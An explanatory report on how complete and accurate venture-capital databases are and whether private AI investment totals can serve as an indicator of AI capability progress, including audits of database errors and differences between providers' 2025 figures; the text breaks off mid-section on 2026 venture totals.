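# How Reliable Private Investment Data Are for Forecasting AI Progress

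## What are private investment data, and why would they say anything about AI progress?

Private investment data are records of the money that companies raise from investors outside the stock market. The basic unit is the funding round, in which a private company sells shares, or promises of shares, to investors. An annual total for AI adds up that year's rounds for every company that somebody has labeled "AI." The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an edition of the yearly statistical compendium from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), puts the total for 2025 at $344.7 billion. Forecasters and policy analysts often cite such totals as a sign of how fast AI will advance.

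Private investment means money that goes into companies through private deals such as venture capital, which buys stakes in young firms with high growth potential, and private equity, the broader category that includes venture capital. It excludes takeovers and stock-market listings. The AI Index also publishes a larger total, "corporate investment", which includes them and was about 70% higher for 2025, so it matters which total a quoted figure refers to. Neither total covers the capital expenditure of the big listed technology companies, which is their spending on long-lived assets such as data centers and chips. Our World in Data's *Global investment in generative AI* (2026), which republishes part of the series, warns that the data therefore underestimate total spending on AI. The exact size of the gap is unknown. *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*,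 a brief from the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly rich countries, cites an experimental estimate of up to €294 billion of AI-related capital formation in the European Union alone in 2023. The OECD puts that at about 2.4 times the AI venture capital it counted worldwide that year, but it appears to have divided euros by dollars, and converting the currencies would make the ratio slightly higher.

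Companies also move from private to public markets. When an AI developer goes public, private investment figures exclude the money it raises from the stock market, whatever happens to its research. SpaceX acquired the AI developer xAI in early 2026 and then raised $75 billion by listing on the stock market. By the middle of the year, OpenAI and Anthropic had also filed confidentially to go public, according to PitchBook (2026), a seller of data on private companies.

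### From a signed contract to a database record

Unlike listed companies, private companies mostly don't have to publish their accounts, and the funds that invest in them are hardly more open. US venture capitalists are typically exempt from the Investment Company Act of 1940 and disclose little to regulators (Kaplan and Lerner, 2017, *Venture Capital Data*). Venture databases, which are commercial records of funding rounds, therefore have to compile each entry from whatever information about the deal is available.

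On September 2, 2025, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced a $13 billion funding round at a post-money valuation of $183 billion. The post-money valuation is the share price in the latest round multiplied by the number of shares that exist afterwards, so it includes the new money. The buyers got about 7% of the company (13 ÷ 183), and only the $13 billion is investment. The $183 billion is a rough calculation that ignores special terms in the contract, such as a right for some shareholders to get their money back first in a sale. Kaplan and Lerner cite examples in which properly accounting for such terms changes the valuation by 75%.

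In the United States, a company that sells unregistered securities under Regulation D's exemptions must send the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) a notice called Form D within 15 days of the first sale. The SEC's *Filing a Form D Notice* (2024) defines the date of that sale as the day the first investor is "irrevocably contractually committed to invest". The form can therefore record a commitment, meaning money promised or announced but not yet paid, and a sum can appear in a database before the company receives it. Anyone can read the form on EDGAR, the SEC's online archive. According to *Form D*, a help page from the investment platform MicroVentures, it includes the names of the company's executives, the date of first sale and the size of the offering. Kaplan and Lerner note that it does not name the investors. Some companies also miss the deadline, and National Law Review reports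 one set of fines for late filing that totaled $430,000.

News reports are probably the databases' first source for a round the size of Anthropic's. According to PitchBook's *Help* page, news is the largest source in the company's research process. One team reads a curated list of outlets, including the press-release services BusinessWire and PR Newswire. Another uses machine learning to search everything else for names that PitchBook tracks. Both teams pass what they find to colleagues, who look for supporting evidence in Form Ds, earnings reports and the funded company's website.

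CB Insights, a competitor, once described the machine part of such work in more detail. The post is undated and old, so the particulars have surely changed, but it gives a fair idea of the sequence:

1. Software sorts each article by type of event, to separate financings from, say, new hires.
2. It picks out names, dates and amounts, and works out who is paying whom.
3. It groups articles that seem to concern the same deal. More articles, from more reputable outlets, raise confidence in the record.
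4. It checks for repeats, since a story about a new product may mention an earlier round.
5. An analyst approves or corrects the result.

At the time, algorithms gathered 70% of CB Insights' data. Investors sent in the other 30%, up from around 10% a year before, and CB Insights thought they did so partly to show their portfolios to its clients. In *How is AI impacting PitchBook data gathering and processing?* (2026), PitchBook's owner, Morningstar, describes a similar division of labor, with AI taking in and classifying the material and people validating it.

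PitchBook then calls or emails a company within 48 hours of publishing a new round on its profile, and every quarter it invites firms to review their entries. They can add details the press release left out or ignore the request. If a detail is still missing, PitchBook may use a rule to fill it in. For example, a "seed" round is a young company's first serious funding. In its US data, PitchBook applies that label to any regulatory filing for less than $10 million with unknown investors, unless the round meets the conditions for the even earlier "pre-seed" stage.

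All this makes the databases more likely to include rounds whose parties want publicity. Funds will report successes they want to advertise, but according to Kaplan and Lerner, angel investors, the individuals who put their own money into very young companies, are very reluctant to share information about their activities. Kaplan and Lerner also judged that both of the long-established databases of their day had incomplete coverage, meaning that they contained only a share of actual funding rounds.

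### Who turns the records into AI totals

Calculating AI investment from a list of funding rounds requires a classification rule, which is a procedure for deciding whether a company or deal counts as AI. The organization that applies the rule is often different from the one that collected the records.

The AI Index gets its figures from Quid, a data-analysis company. According to Stanford HAI's appendix on its sources, Quid takes company data from Capital IQ, a financial database, and uses Crunchbase for whatever Capital IQ lacks. A keyword search for "artificial intelligence", "AI", "machine learning" or "deep learning" then selects the companies. Crunchbase itself combines web data, government filings, information from investors and employees, and feeds from data partners (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The figures in an Our World in Data chart may therefore be four or five sources removed from the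 investment contract.

The OECD gets its private investment data from Preqin, a British data company. Preqin collects deals from filings, press releases, news and websites, though its *Venture capital database* page calls one-to-one conversations the backbone of the work. An AI laboratory at the Jožef Stefan Institute in Slovenia processes the records, and the OECD analyzes them. The OECD's methodological note *Preqin data* explains that AI companies are identified by combining Preqin's industry labels with a keyword search of company descriptions.

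PitchBook, Crunchbase and CB Insights publish figures from their own records. PitchBook publishes with the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry body, and Crunchbase with HumanX, an AI conference. Worldwide totals for 2025 ranged from $211 billion in Crunchbase's report to $344.7 billion in the AI Index, with CB Insights' *State of Venture* (2026) at $226 billion. TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape with $163 billion in 2025* (2026) summarizes the Crunchbase report.

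| Database | Publisher of the AI figures | What the figures cover |
|---|---|---|
| Quid | Stanford HAI, in the AI Index | Private financing worldwide of AI companies that have raised more than $1.5 million |
| Preqin | OECD | Venture capital worldwide, without mergers or resales of shares between investors |
| PitchBook | PitchBook with the NVCA | Equity deals of startups with headquarters in the United States |
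| Crunchbase | Crunchbase with HumanX | Funding of AI companies worldwide |
| CB Insights | CB Insights | Venture funding of AI companies worldwide |

Even a source line can mislead, because a newspaper's "PitchBook figure" may come from a subscriber's own search. In such cases, PitchBook requires a disclaimer that its analysts have not reviewed the data.

### Why money might track capability

The usual argument is that companies use investors' money to buy or rent computing hardware, hire researchers and acquire data. They can then train more capable models by using better methods and more training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The OECD supports the first part of this argument. It says that venture capital has supplied the upfront financing needed to develop, train and deploy advanced AI, and that growing AI firms depend on data, compute and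 skilled labor. Older evidence from outside AI also links venture capital to innovation. Kaplan and Lerner cite a 2000 study by Samuel Kortum and Lerner, which found venture capital three to four times more powerful than corporate research and development in spurring innovation. However, that study measured innovation by patents, which is very different from testing what a model can do.

If the spending argument is right, investment should change before AI capabilities do, because developers need money to get chips, and they need the chips to train a model before they can release it.

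Any of these links can fail. Investors may pay a commitment over several years, or never. The company may spend the cash on a sales force. According to the OECD, early funding rounds usually pay for making a product and winning customers, and late ones for entering new markets and preparing for a sale or listing. The amount of computing a billion dollars buys also changes from year to year. Venture databases leave out the decades of government-funded research that, according to the OECD, produced the scientific foundations of AI. Funding can also follow progress in AI rather than cause it. The OECD connects the jump in generative AI funding in 2023 with the release of ChatGPT in late 2022.

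The other argument is that investors may know things that outsiders don't. Before they sign, they may get to see unreleased models, internal test results and customer contracts. They then stake money on what they have seen, so a large round at a high price might reveal some of that information. PitchBook's *Q4 2025 Emerging Tech Indicator*, which is built on roughly this idea, follows the startups that 15 top investors back. It reports that these companies get sold or listed more often than venture-backed companies in general, and at higher valuations. The comparison cannot show whether these investors are good at picking winners or whether their backing helps companies succeed. In either case, they are looking for commercial success, so an investor who expects a mediocre model to sell well should still invest. Interest rates and general sentiment also affect what investors will pay, and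 Our World in Data lists both among the causes of changes in investment that are not specific to AI.

The two arguments require different data. For the spending argument, a forecaster needs to know how many dollars companies have received and spent. For the information argument, the price investors pay and who those investors are provide better evidence, and a sudden change in either is probably more informative than the level. The published AI totals add up dollars, so they suit the spending argument better, but a single deal can still make up a large share of a total. If Quid counted all of OpenAI's $40 billion round of March 2025, that round made up nearly 12% of the AI Index total for the year.

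### What counts as progress, and what an indicator has to do

"AI progress" here means progress in capability, or what AI systems can do when tested. Researchers measure capability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, and with time horizons. A model has a time horizon of two hours, for example, if it completes about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

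Investment data do not measure adoption or revenue. According to the AI Index, the United States leads in AI investment and model development but ranks 24th in the share of its population that uses generative AI, at 28.3%. Stanford HAI, which publishes the Index, calls investment a signal of the technology's "broader economic trajectory", which is not a claim about capability. The OECD urges caution in using its investment findings to anticipate future trends.

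An indicator of capability has to pass three tests. First, it must measure what its users think it measures. An AI investment total can fail this test if coverage is low or uneven, if the classification rule includes companies that merely mention AI in their descriptions, or if much of the money isn't spent on improving models.

A data series must also give stable figures for past periods when someone checks it again. An edition is the series as published on one date, and a revision is a change between editions in the figure for the same past period. Revisions are routine in venture data because database providers keep finding old deals. Crunchbase warns in its method statement, reprinted by CryptoRank (2026), that seed funding amounts increase significantly after a quarter or year has ended. A forecaster who compares this quarter's first figure with last year's, which includes twelve months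 of later additions, may see a slowdown in early funding that never happened.

A leading indicator changes before the thing a forecaster wants to predict, and the spending argument implies that investment is a leading indicator of AI capability. If investment instead changes at the same time as capability, it is less useful, but it could still help forecasters assess companies that keep their best models unreleased and publish few scores. If investment mostly changes afterwards, because investors respond to successful releases, it cannot give forecasters advance warning, however accurate the records are.

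## How complete and accurate are venture databases?

Checking a venture database properly requires comparing it with the contracts behind the funding rounds, which are private. A few finance researchers have obtained some of these contracts from venture capital firms or the institutions that invest in their funds. Their audits are small and mostly old, and none focuses on AI companies, but they are still the best evidence on how many rounds the databases miss and how inaccurate the recorded amounts tend to be.

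### Comparing the records with contracts

Kaplan, Sensoy and Strömberg (2002), in *How well do venture capital databases reflect actual investments?*, checked two US databases against the closing documents of 143 funding rounds. Thirteen venture capital firms supplied the documents, which covered 98 companies from 1986 to 1999. The researchers left out rounds with incomplete documents so that they could treat the contracts as the truth. They then looked for each round in Venture Economics, which said it gathered its data mainly from venture capital firms, and in VentureOne, which said it gathered its data mainly from the companies. A record counted as a match if it included the right venture capital firm, gave an amount and was dated within four months of the contract.

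| What the audit measured | Venture Economics | VentureOne |
|---|---|---|
| Rounds found, out of 143 | 124 (87%) | 116 (81%) |
| Rounds found after 1993, out of 131 | 113 (86%) | 112 (85%) |
| Dollars recorded, as a share of the $1,142 million committed | 70% | 78% |
| Average error in the amount, in either direction (rounds without milestones) | 15% | 8.5% |
| Amounts within 5% of the truth (rounds without milestones) | about 70% | about 80% |
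| Matched rounds dated within a month of the contract | 107 of 124 | 109 of 116 |
| Rounds with a post-money valuation | 39 | 82 |
| Average error in that valuation, in either direction | 29–35% | 16–28% |

Each database missed about 15% of the rounds signed after 1993. For rounds that investors funded without conditions, the recorded amounts were noisy but unbiased. The median record was exactly right, and overstatements were about as common as understatements. Most of the errors should therefore cancel in a total of many such rounds, but the figures for a single company are less reliable, since even VentureOne was off by 25% or more in about one round in ten.

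The databases did worse with the 23 milestone rounds, in which investors release part of the money only after the company meets agreed targets. Venture Economics tended to enter the first payment, so its median record was 45% of the sum committed. VentureOne tended to enter the whole commitment, and its median record was 163% of what the company had received at closing. Neither did so consistently. When a company met its targets and collected the rest, the databases sometimes included that money in the original round and sometimes listed it as a new round, and in one case VentureOne did both. The same problem applies to any AI round whose investors pay in installments.

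VentureOne recorded $889 million for the sample, which was 22% less than investors had committed but slightly more than the $859 million they had paid when the rounds closed. Rounds missing from the database roughly offset commitments entered as if they were cash. A total can therefore look accurate even when many of the records behind it are wrong, and the errors may not offset each other in another year.

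Valuations were the weakest part of both databases. After controlling for industry, location and other company characteristics, Kaplan and colleagues found that VentureOne's rounds with a recorded valuation had post-money values 78% higher than its rounds without one. Anyone using the recorded valuations to infer what investors know would have been relying on an unusually expensive set of companies.

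An audit that starts with real contracts and looks for them in the database can find missing rounds, but not records of rounds that never took place. The sample also came from venture capital firms willing to open their files, and those firms may be more willing to report rounds to databases too. If so, the true share of missing rounds was higher than 15%.

### Comparing the databases with each other

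In 2011 Maats and co-authors repeated the exercise on a larger scale with the same two databases, under their product names VentureXpert (from Venture Economics) and VentureSource (from VentureOne). According to Kaplan and Lerner's summary, Maats and co-authors followed the investments of 40 venture capital funds started between 1993 and 2003. They got information on these investments from outside sources and, for two of the funds, from a large institution that had invested in them.

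For 449 companies that appeared in both databases, VentureXpert listed 2,145 rounds and VentureSource 1,507. This gap of about 40% does not show how many rounds either database missed. Some of VentureXpert's additional rounds may be duplicates, since the 2002 audit found that its predecessor had entered later payments as new rounds. But when the researchers checked both databases against the institution's own records, VentureXpert included many more of the companies that the two funds had backed, so missing data in VentureSource probably explains much of the gap.

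The two databases usually disagreed about a company's funding. They listed the same number of rounds for only 134 of the 449 companies, and the same total investment, to within $1 million, for 113. When the researchers compared individual rounds at 173 companies, only 13 rounds matched on date, amount, number of investors and valuation, although VentureSource had valuations for 262 rounds.

The 2002 audit found VentureOne the more reliable and complete of the two databases. Nine years later its successor, VentureSource, had the worse coverage of rounds, and Kaplan and Lerner judge that the quality of both databases had fallen substantially. VentureSource seemed to have largely abandoned its early attention to valuations, and VentureXpert's information on companies' outcomes had dropped off sharply. Kaplan and Lerner suggest that this is because the most profitable level of checking for a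 data company is lower than researchers would like. A good audit result can therefore go out of date even if the database keeps its name.

The audited error rates describe databases that the main AI totals no longer rely on. Dow Jones sold VentureSource's data to CB Insights in 2020, and VentureXpert passed from Thomson Reuters to what is now the London Stock Exchange Group's data business. Venture Economics was the NVCA's official data partner in 2002, but the NVCA now works with PitchBook. Most AI figures in circulation today come from Capital IQ, PitchBook, Preqin and Crunchbase, which had not received comparable scrutiny when Kaplan and Lerner surveyed the field.

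In 2020, Andre Retterath and Reiner Braun compared 339 actual rounds, raised by 108 mostly European companies, with the records in eight databases. VentureSource, PitchBook and Crunchbase had the best coverage and accuracy. This is mildly reassuring for users of the PitchBook and Crunchbase totals, but less so for users of the AI Index, which draws on Crunchbase only where Capital IQ has no data.

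*Data sources for entrepreneurial finance research* (Standaert and Verbouw, 2026) discusses ways to overcome "historical weaknesses in coverage and accuracy", such as combining several sources. Combining sources should recover some missing rounds, but if two databases give different dates and amounts for the same round, a careless merge will count it twice. Maats and co-authors found that only 190 of the 591 dated rounds in the smaller database had the same date in the larger one, so double counting would be common.

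### Which rounds go missing

Missing rounds would do little harm to trends if they were a random sample, but those missing from Venture Economics were not. The estimates by Kaplan and colleagues imply that doubling a round's size multiplied its odds of being included by about 2.6. The estimated chance of inclusion was 98.4% for a company in California and 89.5% for one elsewhere, so the database somewhat overstated California's share of venture capital. VentureOne had no statistically significant bias by size or location, but its estimates pointed in the same direction, and 143 rounds is a small sample for ruling out bias.

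Coverage of AI investment may be similarly uneven across countries. A database built by English-speaking staff from press reports will probably find a seed round in San Francisco more easily than one in Chengdu or São Paulo. The audits cannot show how large this effect is, because their samples are American or European.

The evidence on failed companies is mixed. In 2002, companies that later went public were no more likely than others to be in either database, but Venture Economics was about three times as likely to have a valuation for them (37.3% against 12.8%). The problem is clearer for companies that had closed. Maats and co-authors found that VentureXpert listed fewer than 10% of investments as defunct when the real figure was above 20%, and that the companies missing from VentureSource were mostly failures. Closed companies have no staff left to answer a database provider's emails,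 and their investors have little wish to publicize the failure.

If a database omits companies that spent their money and produced nothing, anyone who uses it to compare AI investment with AI results will overestimate how much progress each dollar bought.

Some start-ups also keep their rounds out of the record on purpose, because competitors can learn from a Form D that a company has raised money and roughly how much. Companies that raise money under Regulation D must file the form, but a company can instead rely on Section 4(a)(2) of the Securities Act, a general exemption for sales that involve no public offering, which doesn't require one. The company gives up some legal certainty and may have to deal with state securities laws separately, but it can keep its round off the SEC's website. Others simply don't file. In both cases, a database that depends on regulatory filings will miss the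 round until the company or an investor discloses it.

A young AI laboratory has good reason to keep its early funding rounds secret, because its first hires and research direction are worth hiding. When it later announces a large round, a database may add the earlier ones too, but until then they are missing from the data. Renamed companies cause a smaller problem. Kaplan and Lerner note that both of the older databases indexed companies only by their latest name and recorded former names haphazardly, which makes it hard to match companies with old documents.

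Databases also list some rounds without an amount. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2023* (2023) counts 3,538 private AI rounds in 2022, of which 540, or 15%, have an undisclosed size. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) counts 680 out of 3,639, or 19%, for 2023. These rounds seem to add nothing to the dollar totals, because the 2024 report's average round of $32.4 million for 2023 equals the year's $95.99 billion divided by the 2,959 rounds with a known size. The 2023 total is therefore too low by whatever the 680 rounds raised, which is a modest sum if they resemble the small rounds that databases tend to miss.

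### Why a few large records matter most

Retterath and Braun's sample is useful for judging how well databases cover small rounds, particularly European ones. An analyst who wants to count new AI start-ups in Germany or compare seed funding across countries should expect the kinds of gaps they studied. Their results are much less relevant to a $10 billion round at an American AI developer. Such a round comes with a press release, hundreds of news stories and often statements from several investors, so at least one major database will almost certainly record it.

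Databases are likely to make different errors on huge rounds. They may enter the announced sum when investors have paid only part of it, list an extension as a separate round, include debt, or get the currency wrong. An audit of mostly small, simple deals contains few such errors. The milestone rounds of the 1990s are probably a better guide, and both databases made their largest errors in recorded amounts on those rounds.

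These errors also do more damage than they would in a total made up of many similar rounds. Suppose that each recorded amount has an independent random error with a typical size of *e*, as a fraction of the true amount, and that round *i* makes up a share *sᵢ* of the total. The typical error in the total is then

*e* × √(*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₙ²).

With 3,000 rounds of equal size, the square root is about 1/55, so an error of 15% per round shrinks to less than 0.3% of the total. But if one round accounts for 12% of the total, as OpenAI's $40 billion round may have done in the AI Index for 2025, a 15% error in that round alone changes the total by 1.8%. The older databases were tolerable for annual sums because errors cancel across many rounds of similar size, but AI investment is no longer spread that evenly.

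The formula assumes modest errors, but Kaplan and colleagues report in a footnote that Venture Economics had entered one round at more than 30 times its real size. They deleted the record before calculating their results. The average round in their sample was about $8 million, and an error of that scale in an average round would have added $240 million, or 30%, to the database's total for the sample. The mistake could be detected without the contract, because the same record gave a post-money valuation equal to the true size of the round. A post-money valuation includes the money just raised, so it cannot be smaller than the round.

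### Two suspicious billion-dollar rounds

In a more recent case, Stanford HAI's 2023 AI Index report used data from Quid to list the five largest private AI investments of 2022. Idience of South Korea is second, with $2.15 billion. The Argentine drone company Uali is listed at $1.50 billion, the same amount as the US defense company Anduril.

Uali uses drones and image analysis to inspect oil rigs, wind farms and other energy equipment. The Argentine newspaper El Cronista reported that Uali had announced a $1.6 million funding round from English investment funds, the software company Globant and private investors. The article, which quotes Uali's technology chief at length, says the company has just over 30 employees. The article is undated, but it mentions that Uali will attend the coming G20, and a profile from Argentina's foreign ministry lists a G20 start-up award for 2022.

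British sources report a round of similar size. *Drone company planning for expansion after landing £1.5m funding*, a TheBusinessDesk.com article that quotes Uali's chief executive, describes a £625,000 investment by a public fund for Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly as part of a £1.55 million round. Field Seymour Parkes, the law firm that advised the fund, gives the same two figures. The British and Argentine reports probably describe the same round, though £1.55 million was worth a little more than $1.6 million at the time.

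The $1.50 billion record is therefore too high by a factor of about 900, most likely because a person or program read millions as billions. Briter's *Uali* page omits the 2022 round and shows only one deal, worth $1.7 million and dated December 2024.

Idience is a subsidiary of the Ildong pharmaceutical group and develops a cancer drug called venadaparib, so its place in an AI list is odd. Cho, in *Ildong Holdings Affiliate Idience Secures 33 Billion KRW Investment*, reports that the company announced its first money from financial investors, 33 billion won with another 7 billion to follow. Lee, in *Ildong Pharmaceutical Group's Idience Accelerates IPO*, reports that Idience announced in October 2022 that it had chosen a bank to manage a stock-market listing and planned to attract more investment, but the article mentions no large round.

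The 2022 figure comes from a trade press article, Chon (2024), *Dong-A, Ildong join hands…R&D synergy and resources secured*, which reports that Idience raised 15 billion won that year from its parent company and others. In May 2024 another drug company, Dong-A ST, invested 25 billion won, which BioWorld converts to $18.45 million. At that exchange rate, the 2022 round was worth about $11 million. Idience had raised 90 billion won in total, or about $66 million, since its founding in 2019, including Dong-A's investment. The earlier investments Chon lists add up to 60 billion won rather than the stated 65 billion, but that discrepancy is trivial next to $2.15 billion.

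The price of the 2024 deal is another check on the AI Index record. Dong-A received 19.1 million new shares, and Idience already had 22.5 million outstanding. If every share is worth the same, the company was worth about 54 billion won, or $40 million, after the investment. For the record to be right, Idience would have had to lose about $2 billion in two years while running early clinical trials of one drug. The record is almost certainly wrong, although the cause is less clear than in Uali's case. One guess is that someone entered a payment of 2.15 billion won as dollars, which would produce the recorded figure.

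Replacing the two records with the reported amounts has a small effect on the world total for 2022 and a large one on some of the details:

| Figure for 2022 in the 2023 AI Index | As published | With both records replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Private AI investment worldwide | $91.9 billion | $88.2 billion |
| Change from 2021 | −26.7% | −29.6% |
| Rounds above $1 billion (four in 2021) | 6 | 4 |
| South Korea | $3.10 billion (6th) | about $0.96 billion (12th) |
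| Argentina | $1.52 billion (10th) | about $0.02 billion |

Stanford HAI reported that AI deals became rarer in 2022 in every size category except the one above $1 billion. Without Uali and Idience, the number of deals in that category did not grow either. Argentina also appeared to have attracted about twice as much private AI investment as Japan.

Stanford HAI's staff may have doubted the Idience and Uali records. The highlights at the start of the same chapter list the year's "three largest" private investments as GAC Aion (a Chinese electric car maker), Anduril and Celonis (a German software company). They leave out Idience and Uali, but both sums remained in the table of top deals and in the country totals. Stanford HAI's next report, the 2024 edition, shows seven rounds above $1 billion for 2022. This suggests that nobody had removed the two records, though newly found deals could have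 replaced them.

Six records accounted for about $10 billion, or 11%, of the 2022 total, and a quick news search on each company would have exposed the problem with two of them. For users of AI investment data, checking the ten largest deals by hand is probably a better use of time than any statistical correction for missing seed rounds.

Asia Economy's *Stanford AI Index 2024 Report* (2024) used the South Korean figure to report that the country's private AI investment had halved in a year, from $3.1 billion to $1.39 billion. It linked the fall to South Korea's failure to produce any foundation models (large general-purpose AI models) and its loss of AI specialists. But the halving depended on the record for Idience, a cancer-drug company, which showed it raising about 190 times as much as the trade press reported. With that record replaced, investment rose by about 45%. The true increase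 could be smaller, because the two years' figures come from different editions of the AI Index and the later edition had added more deals for 2022.

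## Which deals count as AI investment?

Publishers would report different AI investment totals even if they had perfect records of every funding round, because they use different classification rules and count different kinds of deals. Published figures for 2025 range from $170.9 billion to $581.7 billion, and both figures come from the same chapter of the AI Index.

### How a company gets the AI label

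The AI Index relies mainly on Quid's keyword search for terms such as "AI" and "machine learning". Our World in Data's *Private investment in AI by region* (2026) notes that Quid also uses industry tags and that some misclassification is possible. Excluding companies that have raised less than $1.5 million since 2013 removes many companies but very little money. Even 10,000 such companies would have raised at most $15 billion over 13 years, or just over $1 billion a year.

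The OECD applies a similar rule to Preqin's data. Such rules are easy to apply and repeat, but they depend on how the company is described. A logistics firm that adds "AI-powered" to its description can be counted as an AI company without changing anything it does. Conversely, a robotics laboratory that describes its work as "autonomous control" uses none of these terms, so Quid would find it only through an industry tag.

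PitchBook tags companies by "vertical", and one of its verticals is "AI & ML" (machine learning). A company can have several tags, and the overlap is large. The Venture Monitor for the fourth quarter of 2025 (PitchBook-NVCA, 2026) lists ten verticals whose market values add up to $14 trillion. It gives AI's value as $3.3 trillion, or nearly 40% of the value of all US venture-backed companies, so those companies must be worth less than $9 trillion in total. Adding PitchBook's AI figure to its figure for online software would therefore count many companies twice.

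CB Insights sorts companies by sector, industry and subindustry, but has no such category for AI. It files OpenAI and Anthropic under "Internet Software & Services", along with many companies that have little to do with AI, and keeps a separate list of AI companies across industries. Some of its choices are debatable. CB Insights describes ByteDance, which owns TikTok and develops large AI models, as a "non-AI" company. It also leaves Project Prometheus, a start-up co-founded by Jeff Bezos, out of its ranking of AI deals for late 2025, although the company's $6.2 billion round is fourth in the ranking for all industries. PitchBook-NVCA counts the same round as an AI deal. Adding it would increase CB Insights' AI total for the year by almost 3%.

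Crunchbase also assigns companies to sectors. Investors and employees supply some of its information, so a company's own view of what it does probably influences the sector it is assigned.

### Which money goes into the total

The publishers all define AI investment by company rather than by project. Once a publisher labels a company as AI, it counts the company's whole funding round, whether the money pays for training models or opening a sales office.

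The AI Index's "corporate investment" of $581.7 billion for 2025 consists of $344.7 billion in private investment, $214.4 billion in takeovers, and about $23 billion in minority stakes and public offerings. Most of the price of a takeover goes to the previous owners, so it does little to fund the company's research. The private investment figure is therefore much better suited to the argument that money buys computing power and talent. According to Stanford HAI, about half of private investment, $170.9 billion, went to generative AI companies, whose systems produce text, images or other content, though they made up only 311 of the 3,499 newly funded AI companies.

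CB Insights counts "equity deals only", which should exclude loans but covers more than venture capital. Its lists for late 2025 include private equity rounds and two "corporate minority" investments in OpenAI ($22.5 billion from SoftBank and $1 billion from Disney). The AI Index separates minority stakes from private investment, so its private investment total could leave out a deal that CB Insights counts.

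Our World in Data also converts the AI Index figures to 2021 dollars, so its chart shows a lower total for 2025 than the AI Index does for the same deals.

### The 2025 figures side by side

| Publisher (database) | AI total for 2025 | Share of all venture money | Area | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford HAI (Quid), corporate investment | $581.7 billion | – | World | Private investment, takeovers, minority stakes and public offerings of AI companies |
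| Stanford HAI (Quid), private investment | $344.7 billion | – | World | Private financing, such as venture capital and private equity, of companies that match keywords and tags and have raised over $1.5 million since 2013 |
| Stanford HAI (Quid), generative AI | $170.9 billion | – | World | The part of private investment that went to generative AI companies |
| OECD (Preqin) | roughly $257–286 billion (estimate) | 61% | World | Venture capital for firms that match industry labels and keywords |
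| CB Insights | $225.8 billion | 48% of $469.3 billion | World | Equity deals of companies on its AI list, including private equity rounds and corporate minority stakes |
| PitchBook-NVCA | $222.1 billion | 65.4% of $339.4 billion | United States | Venture deals of companies with the AI & ML tag |
| Crunchbase | $211 billion | about half of $422 billion | World | Funding of AI companies |

The 61% comes from the OECD's *AI firms capture 61 percent of global venture capital in 2025* (2026). The dollar range next to it is that share multiplied by the world totals from Crunchbase and CB Insights, so it is only a rough guide.

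For the United States alone, Crunchbase reports $166 billion in AI investment, PitchBook $222 billion and Quid $286 billion. CB Insights' figure of $226 billion is close to PitchBook's, but it covers the whole world.

The providers agree much more closely on growth over two years than on the amount invested. AI investment in 2025 was 3.2 times its 2023 level according to Crunchbase, 3.3 times according to Quid, and 3.4 times according to both CB Insights and PitchBook's US data. Estimates of growth in 2025 alone vary more, from 85% in the Crunchbase figures that TechBriefly reports to 127.5% in the AI Index. Forecasters can therefore rely on these data more for growth rates than for levels, especially over more than one year. The four two-year estimates are not independent, however, because the same few companies probably dominate every provider's total. The OECD finds that deals above $1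 billion made up roughly half of AI investment by value in 2025.

### How much of the gap comes from the label

An AI total equals *V* × *s*, where *V* is all the venture money a provider records and *s* is the share it labels as AI. The difference between two providers' AI totals can then be split exactly:

*V*₁*s*₁ − *V*₂*s*₂ = (*V*₁ − *V*₂) × (*s*₁ + *s*₂)/2 + (*s*₁ − *s*₂) × (*V*₁ + *V*₂)/2.

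The term with *V*₁ − *V*₂ reflects each provider's coverage and the kinds of deals it includes, while the term with *s*₁ − *s*₂ mostly reflects the classification rule. The separation is imperfect because a database that misses a large AI round will have both a lower *V* and a lower *s*.

CB Insights' total for global AI investment in 2025 is about $15 billion higher than Crunchbase's. CB Insights counts more investment overall, which adds roughly $23 billion to the gap, but it labels a slightly smaller share of it as AI, which subtracts about $8 billion. Because the two providers seem to label similar shares of the money as AI, most of the difference comes from which deals they include in their overall totals.

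PitchBook's AI label appears to be broader than CB Insights'. The two providers recorded similar totals for venture funding of US companies in all industries, $339 billion at PitchBook and $328 billion at CB Insights, but PitchBook labels 65.4% of its total as AI, compared with an estimated 54–59% for CB Insights. The estimate multiplies CB Insights' worldwide AI total by the US share of worldwide AI funding, which was 79% in Crunchbase's data, 83% in Quid's, and 86% in CB Insights' own data for the last quarter of the year. This gives $178–194 billion of US AI funding. On this estimate, about $7 billion of the gap between the providers' US AI figures comes from their different overall totals, and the remaining $21–37 billion comes from the AI label.

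Quid's figure is harder to explain. Quid counted $286 billion of private AI investment in the United States, which equals 84% of the US venture capital that PitchBook recorded across all industries. To reach that figure using PitchBook's deals, Quid would have to label as AI more than half of the money that PitchBook considers non-AI. A keyword rule could conceivably do that, but Quid's total more likely includes private equity and other deals that PitchBook's venture figure leaves out.

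Quid recorded fewer AI deals than CB Insights in 2025 (5,505 against 6,913), but its average deal was larger ($66.5 million against $44.8 million), so better coverage of small rounds does not explain its higher total. About 90% of the $134 billion gap between Quid and Crunchbase comes from US companies, whose large rounds are the easiest for any database to find. Comparing Quid's 28 deals above $1 billion with the other providers' lists would probably explain most of the gap.

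Totals can also differ because data providers date deals differently, even when their definitions match. For the last quarter of 2025, CB Insights put US venture funding at $114.9 billion and PitchBook put it at $91.6 billion. The $23.3 billion gap is close to the size of SoftBank's $22.5 billion investment in OpenAI, which CB Insights dated to October. PitchBook-NVCA name Anthropic's $15 billion round as the largest of that quarter, so they can't have included SoftBank's investment there. They had probably counted it in March as part of OpenAI's $40 billion round. This difference in dating has little effect on annual totals but a large effect on a quarterly chart.

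### Two thirds or five sixths of venture capital in 2026?

In October 2026, the press reported two different global totals for venture funding in the first three quarters of the year. *Мировой венчур пошел на рекорд* (2026), an article in the Russian business newspaper Kommersant, reports $698 billion, a figure from CB Insights. That figure is consistent with CB Insights' totals of $286 billion for the first quarter (*State of Venture Q1’26*, 2026) and more than $200 billion for the second (*AI's second biggest quarter*, 2026). *资本即产能* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site Huxiu, reports $679 billion, a figure from Crunchbase.

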